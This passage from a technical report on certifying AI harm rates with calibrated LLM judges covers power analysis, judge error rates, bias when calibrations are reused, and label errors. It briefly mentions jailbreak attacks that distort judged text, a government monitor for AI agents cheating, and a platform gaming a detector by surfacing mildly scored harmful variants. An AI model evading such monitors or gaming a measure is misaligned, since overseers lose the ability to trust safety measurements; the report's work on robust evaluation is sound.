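C = τ²s(1 − s)/m1 + (1 − τ)²f(1 − f)/m0.

The power is then approximately

Φ( [ J(τ − θ) − z√(τ′(1 − τ′)/n + C) ] / √(p(1 − p)/n + C) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for α = 5%. The theorem includes a remainder of unknown size, as Theorem 5.1 does, so the formula is good for planning but guarantees nothing.

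The term J(τ − θ) is the difference between the flag rate of a system at the threshold and the flag rate of the system under test. More judged outputs shrink the two terms that contain n but leave C unchanged, so the power never exceeds Φ(J(τ − θ)/√C − z), however large n is.

The judge in the running example has s = 90% and f = 0.5%, estimated from 50 harmful and 1,000 harmless calibration outputs, and the threshold τ is 1%. If the true harm rate is 0.5%, the formula gives a power of 55% with 10,000 judged outputs and 63% with an unlimited number. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,600 harmless calibration outputs, even with unlimited judged outputs.

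If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, C would be zero and the power would approach 100% as n grows. With 10,000 judged outputs, the power would be 99.6%, compared with 55% when s and f are estimated. More generally, Theorem 5.3 states that for large n, the test with estimated error rates always has a higher Type-II error than the test with known ones. Feng and colleagues call the difference the "Oracle Gap".

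### When human labels alone do better

Reviewers who label m random outputs to calibrate a judge could instead count the harmful outputs among them and certify the harm rate without a judge. Theorem 5.4 gives the condition under which calibrating a judge is the better use of those labels.

1. With human labels alone, the standard error of the estimated rate is √[θ(1 − θ)/m]. The threshold is therefore (τ − θ)√m / √[θ(1 − θ)] standard errors above the true rate.
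2. With the judge and unlimited judged outputs, the corrected threshold is J(τ − θ)/√C standard errors above the flag rate. A random calibration set contains about θm harmful and (1 − θ)m harmless outputs, which fixes C.
3. The test with the larger distance has more power. Both m and τ − θ cancel, and squaring gives the condition for the judge to win:

   J²θ(1 − θ) > τ²s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − τ)²f(1 − f)/(1 − θ).

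Suppose the true rate is 1%, the threshold is 2% and the judge catches 90% of harms. If f is 1%, the left side is 0.0078 and the right side is 0.0132, so the judge is not worth using. Each label used to calibrate it is worth about 0.6 of a label used to count harms directly. If f is 0.1%, the two sides are 0.0080 and 0.0046, so the judge is worth using and each calibration label is worth about 1.75 direct labels. The break-even point is f = 0.45%.

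When harms are rare, a judge is worth using only if its false positive rate, f, is well below the harm rate. Even a judge with a low f may still not help, because a random calibration set from a very safe system contains hardly any harms from which to estimate s, the share of harms the judge catches. If the true harm rate is a tenth of the threshold, a judge that catches 90% of harms does worse than using the labels alone, even if it has no false positives.

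The condition is somewhat too favourable to human labels. In their proof, Feng and colleagues base the human-only test's margin on θ(1 − θ), but the test they define earlier uses τ(1 − τ), which is about twice as large in this example. With the test as defined, 80% power takes about 990 human labels without a judge and about 1,030 when the labels are used to calibrate the judge with f = 1%, so using that judge still takes slightly more labels. The judge with f = 0.1% needs about 350.

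That second victory is also doubtful because Theorem 5.4 assumes large samples, and 350 random outputs at a true rate of 1% contain only three or four harms. With so few harms, the normal-approximation test produces far too many false certificates. An exact test on human labels alone needs about 970 labels for 80% power. Those labels would include about ten harms for calibrating the judge. If the judge catches nine of the ten, the two-part bound is 1.8% even with unlimited judged outputs, which is below the threshold. If it catches eight, the bound is 2.25%, which is too high. A judge with s = 90% catches eight or fewer about 26% of the time, while the exact test on the labels alone fails only 20% of the time. So with a guaranteed bound, even a judge this good adds nothing to the labels that reviewers had to collect anyway.

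Lee and colleagues derive the same inequality for estimates, with τ = θ. To meet this condition, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be at least 85.4% accurate when the true rate is 50%, and at least 99.04% accurate when it is 1%. They tested seven judges against the condition using votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to improve on human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini already met the condition.

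Losing to human labels is a weakness of these particular methods, which use the random labels only to learn about the judge and ignore how many of them are harmful. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information, so with the best λ it never does worse than human labels alone. In large samples with many judged outputs, the number of human labels required falls by a fraction

J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)],

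the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the reviewers'. At a true rate of 1%, the judge with f = 1% saves 42% of the labels and the judge with f = 0.1% saves 81%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package, pppower, for calculations of this kind, and its formulas reduce to the classical ones when the predictions carry no information. A saving of 81% would leave about 180 labels with two harms among them, so an evaluator who needs a guarantee cannot count on all of it.

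An evaluator who has a random sample of labels should therefore use the judge to assist an audit. Calibrating the judge is worthwhile when the evaluator can get harmful examples more easily than by random sampling, or can reuse the same calibration set for many systems.

### Dividing labels between harmful and harmless outputs

An evaluator who can choose the mix has to decide how many labels go to each class. Lee and colleagues' Proposition 5.2 gives the split that makes the confidence interval shortest when the judge is accurate. With harm as the positive class, it is

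m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) √[ f/(1 − s) ].

Since s and f are unknown, the paper's method starts with a pilot of about ten outputs per class, estimates s and f after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, and computes the split from those estimates. Each class gets at least as many labels as it had in the pilot. In the paper's simulations with 200 calibration labels, this rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

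They also say that an interval shorter than 0.1 takes about 200 calibration labels, given an equal split, a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and a raw score of 30%. Their formula gives a length of 0.13 for 200 labels in total and 0.096 for 200 of each class, so the figure seems to be the number per class. The example is also strange, because a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers would produce a score of 30% if every answer were wrong. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and the interval is short partly because it is cut off at zero. An interval 10 percentage points wide is too wide to certify a harm rate below 1%.

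The allocation rule works badly for certificates too. In the running example, where the flag rate is 0.6%, the judge would catch nine of ten harmful outputs in a typical pilot and flag none of ten harmless ones. The rule would then split 1,050 labels into 10 for harmful outputs and 1,040 for harmless ones. If the judge catches nine of those 10 harmful outputs and flags five of the harmless ones, the three-part bound is about 1.2%, too high for a certificate at 1%. The bound was 0.83% with 50 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, and it would be just under 0.8% with 250 and 800.

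The rule fails because it minimises the length of an approximate interval, in which an error in s hardly matters when harms are rare. A guaranteed upper bound divides by the lowest plausible value of s, which is far below the estimate when there are few harmful examples. For a judge that catches 90% of harmful examples, the 97.5% lower bound on s is 55.5% with 10 examples, 78.2% with 50 and 85.0% with 200. Going from 10 to 50 examples lowers the two-part bound by 29%, and going from 50 to 200 lowers it by another 8%.

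Every bound needs labeled harmful outputs, although the two-part bound can do without labeled harmless ones. Without labeled harmful outputs, a cautious analysis has to allow for a judge that catches nothing (s = 0). Such a judge's results are compatible with any harm rate, so they can't support a certificate. The first few dozen labels should therefore go to harmful outputs.

### Where the harmful examples come from

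Random sampling turns up few harms, so most evaluators will enrich the calibration set by looking where harms are likely or by constructing them. The measured s then applies to those harms, which may be easier or harder to catch than the ones the system produces.

The worst method is to take harms from the judge's own flags, because the judge has caught all of those by definition and ŝ would be 100%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a richer source. Sampling many answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, without any jailbreak, produced a harmful answer to significantly more prompts than sampling one answer did. But a judge's score decided which answers counted as harmful, so human reviewers would also have to read the unflagged answers before anyone could use this material to calibrate that judge.

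Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs can distort the estimate of the judge's true positive rate, s. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe, and found one false alarm and 13 missed harms. The judge had flagged 99 of the 112 harmful responses in this sample, or 88%, but that equals s only if it flags half of all responses. If it flags 10%, and the error rates within each group stay the same, s is 46% and the true harm rate is 21.6%, more than double the flag rate. The paper describes its reported harm rates as "mild under-estimates", which holds only where flags are common. Evaluators who sample by verdict have to weight the two groups by their real sizes, as in the two-group audit.

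The choice of harms in the calibration set can change a judge's measured s a great deal. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a check in which people labelled 200 responses. Ten were harmful responses that automated screening had confidently passed as safe, and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of them. Among the responses where the screening was uncertain, nine were harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight. Its measured s would therefore be 10% on the first group of harms and 89% on the second.

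The separate data that Feng and colleagues require for choosing a judge also come out of the labelling budget. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), for example, uses one block of the human labels to propose candidate panels of judges, a second to calibrate each panel and a third to choose among them.

### Adding outside knowledge of the judge

Knowing a judge's error rates would raise the power so much that evaluators have reason to use whatever they already know about the judge. Feng and colleagues found that limiting the ranges of ŝ and f̂ helped most with fewer than 50 calibration labels. They suggest, for instance, that evaluators might know that a GPT-4 judge catches over 80% of failures and flags under 20% of acceptable outputs on similar tasks. For rare harms, an upper limit of 20% on f is too loose to help, which leaves only the riskier lower limit on s.

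Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into the estimate. They sort the human-labelled outputs by true label and verdict, which gives four counts, and the other outputs by verdict alone, which gives two more. *Constrained maximum likelihood* picks the values of θ, s and f that make these six counts most probable, considering only values of s and f inside set ranges. For these ranges, Shen and colleagues use the 75% credible intervals for s and f, calculated from the human labels.

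On toxic comments and the SafeRLHF data, the method's mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competitor. Mean squared error is roughly proportional to one over the number of labels, so these reductions are equivalent to having up to about 10% and 43% more human labels.

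Part of the larger gain probably comes from the confidence scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that, with the same trusted labels, calibrating a judge's numerical scores gave an error 93% lower than reducing them to yes or no and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. That experiment compared average quality across three chatbot policies, and the gain may be smaller for rare harms.

Constrained maximum likelihood is a problem for certificates because it can be biased. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce variance, and their Theorem 6.2 shows that if the imposed error rates are wrong, the bias remains however much data the evaluator collects. Errors in s and f contribute to the bias in the ratio θ to 1 − θ, so f matters most when harms are rare. For example, if f is 0.5% but the evaluator constrains it to be at least 0.8%, with s = 90% and far more judged than human-labelled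 outputs, a system with a true harm rate of 1.25% gets an estimate of 0.92%. Judging more outputs then makes the evaluator more likely to wrongly certify that the rate is below 1%.

Ranges taken from the data are less rigid, but a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time. If the two intervals are independent, both contain their true values only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only fixed values of s and f, not ranges estimated from the same labels. They report bias, variance and mean squared error, but not the rate of false certificates. The true rates in their synthetic tests were between 40% and 60%.

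An earlier workshop version, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, relied on "known bounds on judge performance statistics". Using such bounds is legitimate if they are truly known, but if they come from data, the evaluator has to account for the chance that they are wrong, as the Berger–Boos method does by adding γ to the error probability. Constrained maximum likelihood is a good way to track a harm rate on a small budget, but it makes no such adjustment, so it can't support a certificate on its own.

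### A planning table

The table assumes that α is 5%, that the true harm rate is a tenth of the threshold, and that the judge catches 90% of harms. Each entry gives such a system about a 90% chance of being certified.

- *Human labels alone* is the smallest m for which (1 − τ)^m + mτ(1 − τ)^(m−1) ≤ 5%. It allows one harm in the sample.
- *Judged outputs* is the n at which p_U ≤ τs_L, the two-part bound, usually holds. It assumes 50 known harms for calibration and a false positive rate of τ/10.
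- *Extra harmless labels* applies to a judge with f = 1%. It is the m0 at which f_L ≥ (p − τs_L)/(1 − τ) usually holds. This is the three-part bound, rearranged for unlimited judged outputs.

| Threshold τ | Human labels alone | Judged outputs, with 50 known harms and f = τ/10 | Extra harmless labels if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 320 | none |
| 1% | 473 | 1,600 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 4,742 | 16,000 | about 260,000 |

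In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score. At that ratio, and counting each known harm as one label, using a judge with f = τ/10 costs as much as 70 human labels at τ = 5%, 150 at 1% and 1,050 at 0.1%. This is cheaper than using human labels alone at every threshold, and the saving grows as the threshold falls. But at τ = 0.1%, the judge must raise no more than one false alarm per 10,000 harmless outputs. If f is instead fixed at 1%, the judge is worth using at τ = 5%, costs more than it saves at 1%, and is impractical at 0.1%.

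The saving also depends on already having the 50 harms. Finding them by random sampling from this system would take about 10,000 labels at τ = 5% and 500,000 at τ = 0.1%, far more than certifying the system by hand would need.

All the entries depend strongly on the guess about the true rate. If the true rate is a third of the threshold instead of a tenth, the chance of a certificate falls from about 90% to 53% with human labels alone and to about 40% with the judge. Restoring that chance to 90% at τ = 1% would take about 1,310 human labels instead of 473.

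## Conditions under which the judge's measured error rates carry over

Every correction by s and f, and every bound built on one, rests on six conditions.

| Condition | What goes wrong if it fails | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has the same s and f on the calibration set and the evaluation set | The corrected rate is wrong by an amount that more data does not reduce | s or f differs between systems, or between kinds of output such as short and long ones |
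| The outputs are independent | The bounds are too tight | Harms or judge errors bunch together in outputs from one template or task |
| The judge's model, prompt and cut-off stay fixed | The measured s and f belong to a judge no longer in use | The judge gives new verdicts on stored calibration outputs |
| The calibration set played no part in choosing the judge | The estimate of s is too high | s is lower on freshly labelled outputs |
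| The human labels are correct | s and f measure agreement with the reviewers instead of accuracy | Reviewers disagree, or a more careful review changes their labels |
| The test inputs represent real use | The certificate covers the wrong harm rate | The mix of requests, or the system's behaviour, differs between testing and use |

A finite-sample guarantee gives no protection when one of these conditions fails. Suppose the lenient judge flags 60 of 10,000 outputs from a system with a true harm rate of 1.25%, catching only 40% of the harms. If the harms in the calibration set are more blatant, the judge might catch 45 of 50 there. The two-part bound is then 0.99%, and the evaluator issues a false certificate even though the proof behind the bound is sound.

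### When only the harm rate changes

Labelling a new calibration set for every system is expensive, so evaluators would like to measure s and f once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues defend this practice by assuming that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is harmful. Under that assumption, s and f stay the same when the harm rate changes from one system to the next. The Rogan–Gladen correction then remains valid because it needs only s, f and the new system's flag rate.

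Other corrections fail when the harm rate changes. For example, an evaluator could measure what share of flagged outputs and what share of unflagged outputs are harmful, then apply those shares to the new system, but those shares depend on the harm rate. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (s) and 0.5% of harmless ones (f). If half of all outputs are harmful, more than 99% of flags are correct. If 0.11% are harmful, only one flag in six is correct.

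Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half the answers were correct, and calibration sets in which 25% to 75% were correct. Of the five estimates they compared, only Rogan–Gladen was right on average for every calibration set. Plain prediction-powered inference failed because it needs human labels on answers from the system under test. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and only 25% of the calibration answers are correct. Prediction-powered inference then gives an estimate of 40% correct for the test set, instead of the true 50%.

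The simulation assumes constant error rates, so it can't show whether real judges have them. Lee and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena can't show this either, because they split a single pool of votes at random into calibration and test sets. Lee and colleagues argue that the rates are constant because evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets.

That isn't enough, because s is an average over many kinds of harmful output. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant harms and 30% of subtle ones. If 90% of the calibration harms are blatant, s is 88.5%. If only half of the system's harms are blatant, s is 62.5%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias. A study that compares very ill patients with very healthy ones can make a test look better than it is in an ordinary clinic, and a calibration set of blatant harms and flat refusals can do the same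 for a judge.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or prompt type may affect a judge's errors. They suggest estimating s and f separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then combining them. Each group needs its own labelled harms. The next section covers groups that have none.

### How large the bias is

Ameur and colleagues derive the exact error from reusing s and f. Let s₀ and f₀ be the judge's error rates on the calibration data, and s and f its rates on the system under test. The system's flag rate is θs + (1 − θ)f. Putting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula with s₀ and f₀, and subtracting θ, gives the bias

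B = [ θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(f − f₀) ] / (s₀ − f₀).

This is their Theorem 1. The estimate converges to θ + B as the samples grow, so it converges to θ only if the numerator of B is zero. Lee and colleagues' assumption makes both differences zero.

A negative bias is the dangerous kind because it makes the system look safer than it is. It arises if the judge catches a smaller share of the system's harms (s) than of the calibration harms (s₀), or if its false-alarm rate is lower on the system (f) than in calibration (f₀). Suppose the true harm rate is 1.25%, s₀ is 90% and f₀ is 0.5%. If s falls to 40% and f stays at 0.5%, the estimated harm rate is about 0.55%. If s stays at 90% and f falls to 0.1%, the estimate is about 0.81%. Either error could lead an evaluator to falsely certify that the rate is below 1%, but few evaluators would notice a fall of 0.4 percentage points in f.

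The two-part bound doesn't depend on f, so only a fall in s can invalidate it, and an evaluator can calculate how far s can fall before that happens. With 60 flags in 10,000 outputs, the 95% upper bound on the flag rate is 0.74%, so the true harm rate is below 1% as long as the judge catches more than about 74% of the system's harms. An evaluator can publish the 74% figure with the certificate so that readers can decide whether the judge plausibly exceeds it.

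Ameur and colleagues' theorem assumes that the judge gives the same verdict with the same probability on the same kind of output, whichever system produced it. Bias still arises if systems produce different mixes of outputs and the judge is more accurate on some kinds than others. Both conditions are necessary; for example, a judge that is equally accurate on all kinds of harm has the same s for any mix.

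This also gives a way to allow for a limited change in the mix of harms. If no kind of harm is more than c times as common among the system's harms as among the calibration harms, the judge's miss rate can be at most c times as high. With 45 of 50 known harms caught, the 97.5% upper bound on the miss rate is 21.8%. Allowing for c = 2 raises this to 43.6%, and the two-part bound rises from 0.99% to 1.37%. A limited change can therefore turn a narrow pass into a failure, though the evaluator would need a good reason to believe in a particular c.

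In Ameur and colleagues' simulation of four AI agents, the correction used the exact average error rates from the calibration data, so all the remaining bias, up to 24.5 percentage points, came from applying those averages to agents with a different mix of outputs. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and the corrected scores never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. When the correction instead used the exact error rates for each kind of output, coverage rose to 93.9%. Because the benchmark is partly synthetic, these results show how badly reusing average error rates can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

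Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote is not a reliable fix. If the votes are independent, a judge that catches 90% of one kind of harm and 40% of another will catch 97% and 35% with three votes. Its average may improve, but the gap between the two kinds grows from 50 points to 62, so a change in the mix of harms shifts the judge's overall catch rate more. A random human audit of the new system, described in an earlier section, is the dependable remedy.

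### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler derives the same formula for reusing one model's calibration on another, and emphasises that it divides any difference in the judge's error rates between the two models by J. Any method that shares a calibration set must do this, because a judge with a small J shrinks the difference between the two models' flag rates, and recovering the real difference means dividing by J. Even PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimate if it has to use another model's calibration labels.

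Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler calibrated the judges on a third of the questions, using answers from only one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, then used the results to correct both models' scores.

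On biology questions, the other model, Gemma 3 12B, was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The corrected scores put it behind by 33.0 points with Mistral Large and 21.8 with Gemma 4. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that the wrong model was more accurate.

The cause was that the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The uncorrected scores already ranked the two models in the wrong order, by 12.7 points, and dividing by a J of 0.38 enlarged the error. The corrected estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 24%, while its true accuracy was 77%. With the measured error rates, the formula for B predicts about 45 points of that 52-point error.

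Calibrating separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the result was too uncertain to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with labels from both models got the direction right but estimated the difference at about 14 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference, ΔJ, is close to zero. On mathematics questions, the intervals for ΔJ included zero with both judges. Yet the shared calibration gave differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points between models that were actually 0.3 points apart, and the intervals for those differences excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

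For rare harms, ΔJ is a poor check even with large samples, since s and f can both rise by the same amount without changing J. On the engineering questions, Mistral Large wrongly accepted 36% of Gemma 3's incorrect answers and 20% of Qwen's. The interval for that difference excluded zero, but the interval for ΔJ included zero, so a check on ΔJ would have missed the difference. The shared calibration put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. An evaluator should compare s and f separately, with special attention to f.

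The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how far to trust the assumption that error rates stay constant. Fiedler's judges were poor, with J between 0.09 and 0.67 on the four subjects, and a safety judge with J near 0.9 would enlarge errors much less. But at a threshold of 1%, a change of half a percentage point in f is enough to decide the certification result, however high J is.

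The assumption is also hardest to check for very safe systems, where checking it would be most useful. A thousand random outputs from such a system would give a fair estimate of f but contain too few harms to check s. An evaluator who wants to reuse s therefore has to argue for it from what they know about the judge and the system's likely harms.

### How much judges vary in practice

Evidence from AI agents suggests that s can fall sharply. AgentRewardBench is a 2025 collection of recorded runs by web-browsing agents, each with expert labels and automatic verdicts. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of how often three judges recognised successful runs of different lengths.

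| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave biases between +9.7 and −18.6 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that length alone may not cause the fall, because long runs may also differ in other ways. A "positive" here is a success, not a harm, but if a judge of rule breaches lost accuracy on long runs as AER does, an evaluator who had calibrated it on short runs would underestimate the breach rate in long ones by a factor of more than four.

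*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines safety judges directly, on responses to harmful requests. It describes three changes that can alter a judge's accuracy:

- **Attack shift:** attempts to get around a model's safeguards can produce distorted text unlike the harmful responses on which developers trained the judge.
- **Model shift:** evaluators apply a judge to models that write differently from those used to validate it.
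- **Data shift:** some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

The study used 100 requests from the HarmBench test suite, four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five attacks (ways of posing the requests). People rated responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. They labelled 6,642 responses, though the paper also gives the total as 6,442. The researchers then compared four judges with these labels on a subset of 2,746 responses, in which half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful.

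On a balanced set like this, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, and J is twice the accuracy minus one. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both), so J was about 0.1. J also varied between models. On plain requests with no attack, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so J was about −0.10 and 0.16 respectively.

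Changing the judge's cut-off would not have solved the problem. For JailJudge on Llama's responses, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates two classes across all cut-offs, was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A panel of judges would not have been a safe substitute for human labels either, because on several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Restricting the test to the 41 kinds of request they handled best raised the average accuracy to 70%, but a certificate from that subset would not cover the harms that judges classify less accurately.

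These accuracies cover only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because the researchers had people label only those to save labour. They are therefore not s and f for all of a model's outputs. People considered just 22% of the flagged responses harmful, so StrongREJECT had misclassified the rest. The sample lacks ordinary refusals, which are easy to classify. If harmless responses like those in the sample made up 1% of all harmless outputs and a judge flagged half of them, they would add only 0.5 percentage points to f. The sample also lacks harms that StrongREJECT missed, so the study doesn't measure what share of all harms the judges catch. It does show that a judge's accuracy on difficult responses can depend on which model wrote them, and a correction by s and f depends most on these responses.

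### Changing or choosing the judge

A judge's measured error rates apply only to the model, prompt and cut-off used to measure them. Companies that host language models sometimes update or withdraw them without notice, so a judge can change even if the evaluator does nothing. An evaluator who keeps the calibration outputs can check for changes by running the judge on them again, which requires no new human labels. Fiedler notes that an evaluator can calibrate a replacement judge in the same way.

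Some judges also give different verdicts on the same output across runs. This is not a problem if the evaluator uses the judge the same way on the calibration and evaluation sets, because s and f then average over the judge's randomness. But if the evaluator takes one verdict per calibration output and the majority of five per evaluation output, the measured s and f apply to single verdicts, and the values for majority verdicts can differ.

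Stored calibration outputs become less trustworthy if the evaluator also uses them to improve the judge. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 versions of a judge's prompt on 50 known harms, and every version has a true s of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best version will catch at least 41 of the 50 more than half the time, so its measured s will be at least 82%. The chance that at least one version has a 97.5% lower bound above 70% is 31%, not the 2.5% the evaluator intended.

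Testing the winning version on 50 new harms removes the problem. The evaluator can instead divide the error probability by the number of versions. For a judge that catches 45 of 50 harms, dividing by 20 versions lowers s_L from 78.2% to 71.1%. With 60 flags in 10,000 outputs, the two-part bound then rises from 0.99% to 1.09%, and the evaluator can no longer certify the harm rate.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) combines these remedies to choose the prompt for a language model that blocks malicious requests. Its basic method is called CPS.

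1. Use training data to generate N candidate prompts.
2. Run each candidate on separate certification data, and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks it misses, with an error probability of δ/N.
3. Keep the candidates whose bound is at or below a chosen limit.
4. Among these, choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests. If none passed, choose nothing.

The missed share is 1 − s, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt that passes has an s of at least 1 minus the limit. An evaluator could use 1 minus the limit as s_L in the two-part bound and count δ towards α. Choosing the prompt with the fewest false alarms is also safe for a certificate, because an f̂ that is too low only makes the evaluator more cautious.

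CPS fails if none of its candidate prompts is good enough. Another method, CRISP, keeps generating new prompts based on earlier results, which would normally invalidate the bounds. To keep the bounds valid, CRISP limits how much information from the certification data reaches the search. It uses those data only for prompts that have already passed on the training data. If the bound from the training data is more conservative than the one from the certification data, the search receives only the training bound. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure, which uses up part of the error budget, and the search ends when the budget runs out.

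On four data sets, the chosen prompts stayed within the permitted miss rate on held-out examples. Both methods assume that the attacks used for certification come from the same population as those the guardrail will face, so they handle selection but not a change in the mix of attacks.

Evaluators often tune a judge without a procedure of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised a monitor for cheating several times to reduce its false alarms, then used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating, which is sensible for reporting a problem, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

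### Outputs that come in families

Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and the judge's verdicts on the answers tend to be right or wrong together. This reduces the information in a large evaluation set, as an earlier section described, and the loss can be worse in a small set of known harms. Suppose the 50 calibration harms come from ten templates with five outputs each, and the judge either catches all five outputs from a template or misses all five. If it catches those from nine of the ten templates, ŝ is still 90%, but there are only ten independent observations. The 97.5% lower bound on s falls from 78.2% to 55.5%, and the two-part bound rises from 0.99% to 1.39%.

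Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated all 400 tasks as independent wrongly declared at least one system better than another in 18.8% of simulations, when the limit was 5%. Treating each repository as the independent unit reduced that rate to 3.5%.

The simplest way to keep the exact binomial bounds is to draw families at random and use one random output from each. This discards some data and weights every family equally, which may not match how often users make each kind of request. If the evaluator keeps all the outputs, the analysis has to allow for differences between families, and most methods for this are approximate when there are few families.

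### Errors in the human labels

The standard behind a certificate is usually stricter than the judgment of the particular reviewers who label the outputs. It might be the opinion of experts with enough time, for example. Ordinary reviewers will sometimes depart from that standard, so their labels can be wrong. Their labels are correct by definition if "harmful" just means that these reviewers call an output harmful.

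Medicine has the same problem, because researchers evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, distinguishes a test's "apparent" sensitivity, measured against the older test, from its true sensitivity. In one study, BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, missed 15.4% of the infections that laboratory PCR tests had found.

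Suppose PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives. The rapid test then catches 84.6% of those, or about 76% of all infections, plus an unknown share of the infections PCR missed. If it catches none of the infections PCR missed, it misses 23.9% of all infections. Obradović calculates from the data that the true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%, so the apparent miss rate of 15.4% is too low.

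If the two tests made independent errors, the apparent and true sensitivity would be equal in this example. They differ because when one test gets a sample wrong, the other may well get it wrong too. Judges and reviewers plausibly share errors in the same way, since both can miss a subtle harm. If reviewers find 90% of harms and the judge misses the other 10%, s_L in the running example falls from 78.2% to 70.4%, and the two-part bound rises from 0.99% to 1.10%.

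Harms that reviewers miss also end up among the "harmless" calibration outputs. If the judge correctly flags one of them, the evaluator counts a false alarm, and the correction then subtracts real harms from the flag rate. In the running example, the judge flagged 5 of 1,000 outputs that reviewers had labelled harmless. If three of those five were harmful, f would be about 0.2%, and the corrected threshold should be 1.10% instead of 1.40%. The two-part bound avoids this error because it subtracts nothing from the flag rate.

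If the reviewers recheck only the outputs where they disagreed with the judge, they can correct only the mistakes that the judge did not share. When both miss a harm, they agree, so nobody rechecks that output. A second review should therefore also include a random sample of the outputs on which they agreed.

Some disagreements about whether a response is harmful have no correct answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of its hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them. That is good agreement on difficult material, but 5% disagreement is large compared with a threshold of 1%. The paper also counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. An evaluator who required working instructions would be measuring a different harm rate, and the judge would have a different s and f.

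When people systematically disagree, Lee and colleagues suggest defining the target by the range of human judgements. One way is to let θ be the probability that a random reviewer calls a random output harmful. If the evaluator assigns each output to a reviewer at random, the labels are still independent yes-or-no draws, so the binomial bounds apply. The certificate should then name the group of reviewers.

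### Systems that adapt to the measure

A judge's error rates can also change because someone tries to get a good result. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a platform that recommends posts to children and a regulator that scores those posts with an automatic detector. Many posts exist in several versions, with different captions or wording but the same content. The platform can lower its average score by showing the versions the detector rates as mild, without reducing children's exposure to harm.

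In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, every harmful post has a version that scores at least 0.85, but one altered version scores only 0.10. If the regulator accepts any average score up to 0.20, a platform could pass while showing only that harmful version. They fix this by giving every version the highest score that any version of the same post receives. At most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of recommendations can then be harmful, whatever the platform shows.

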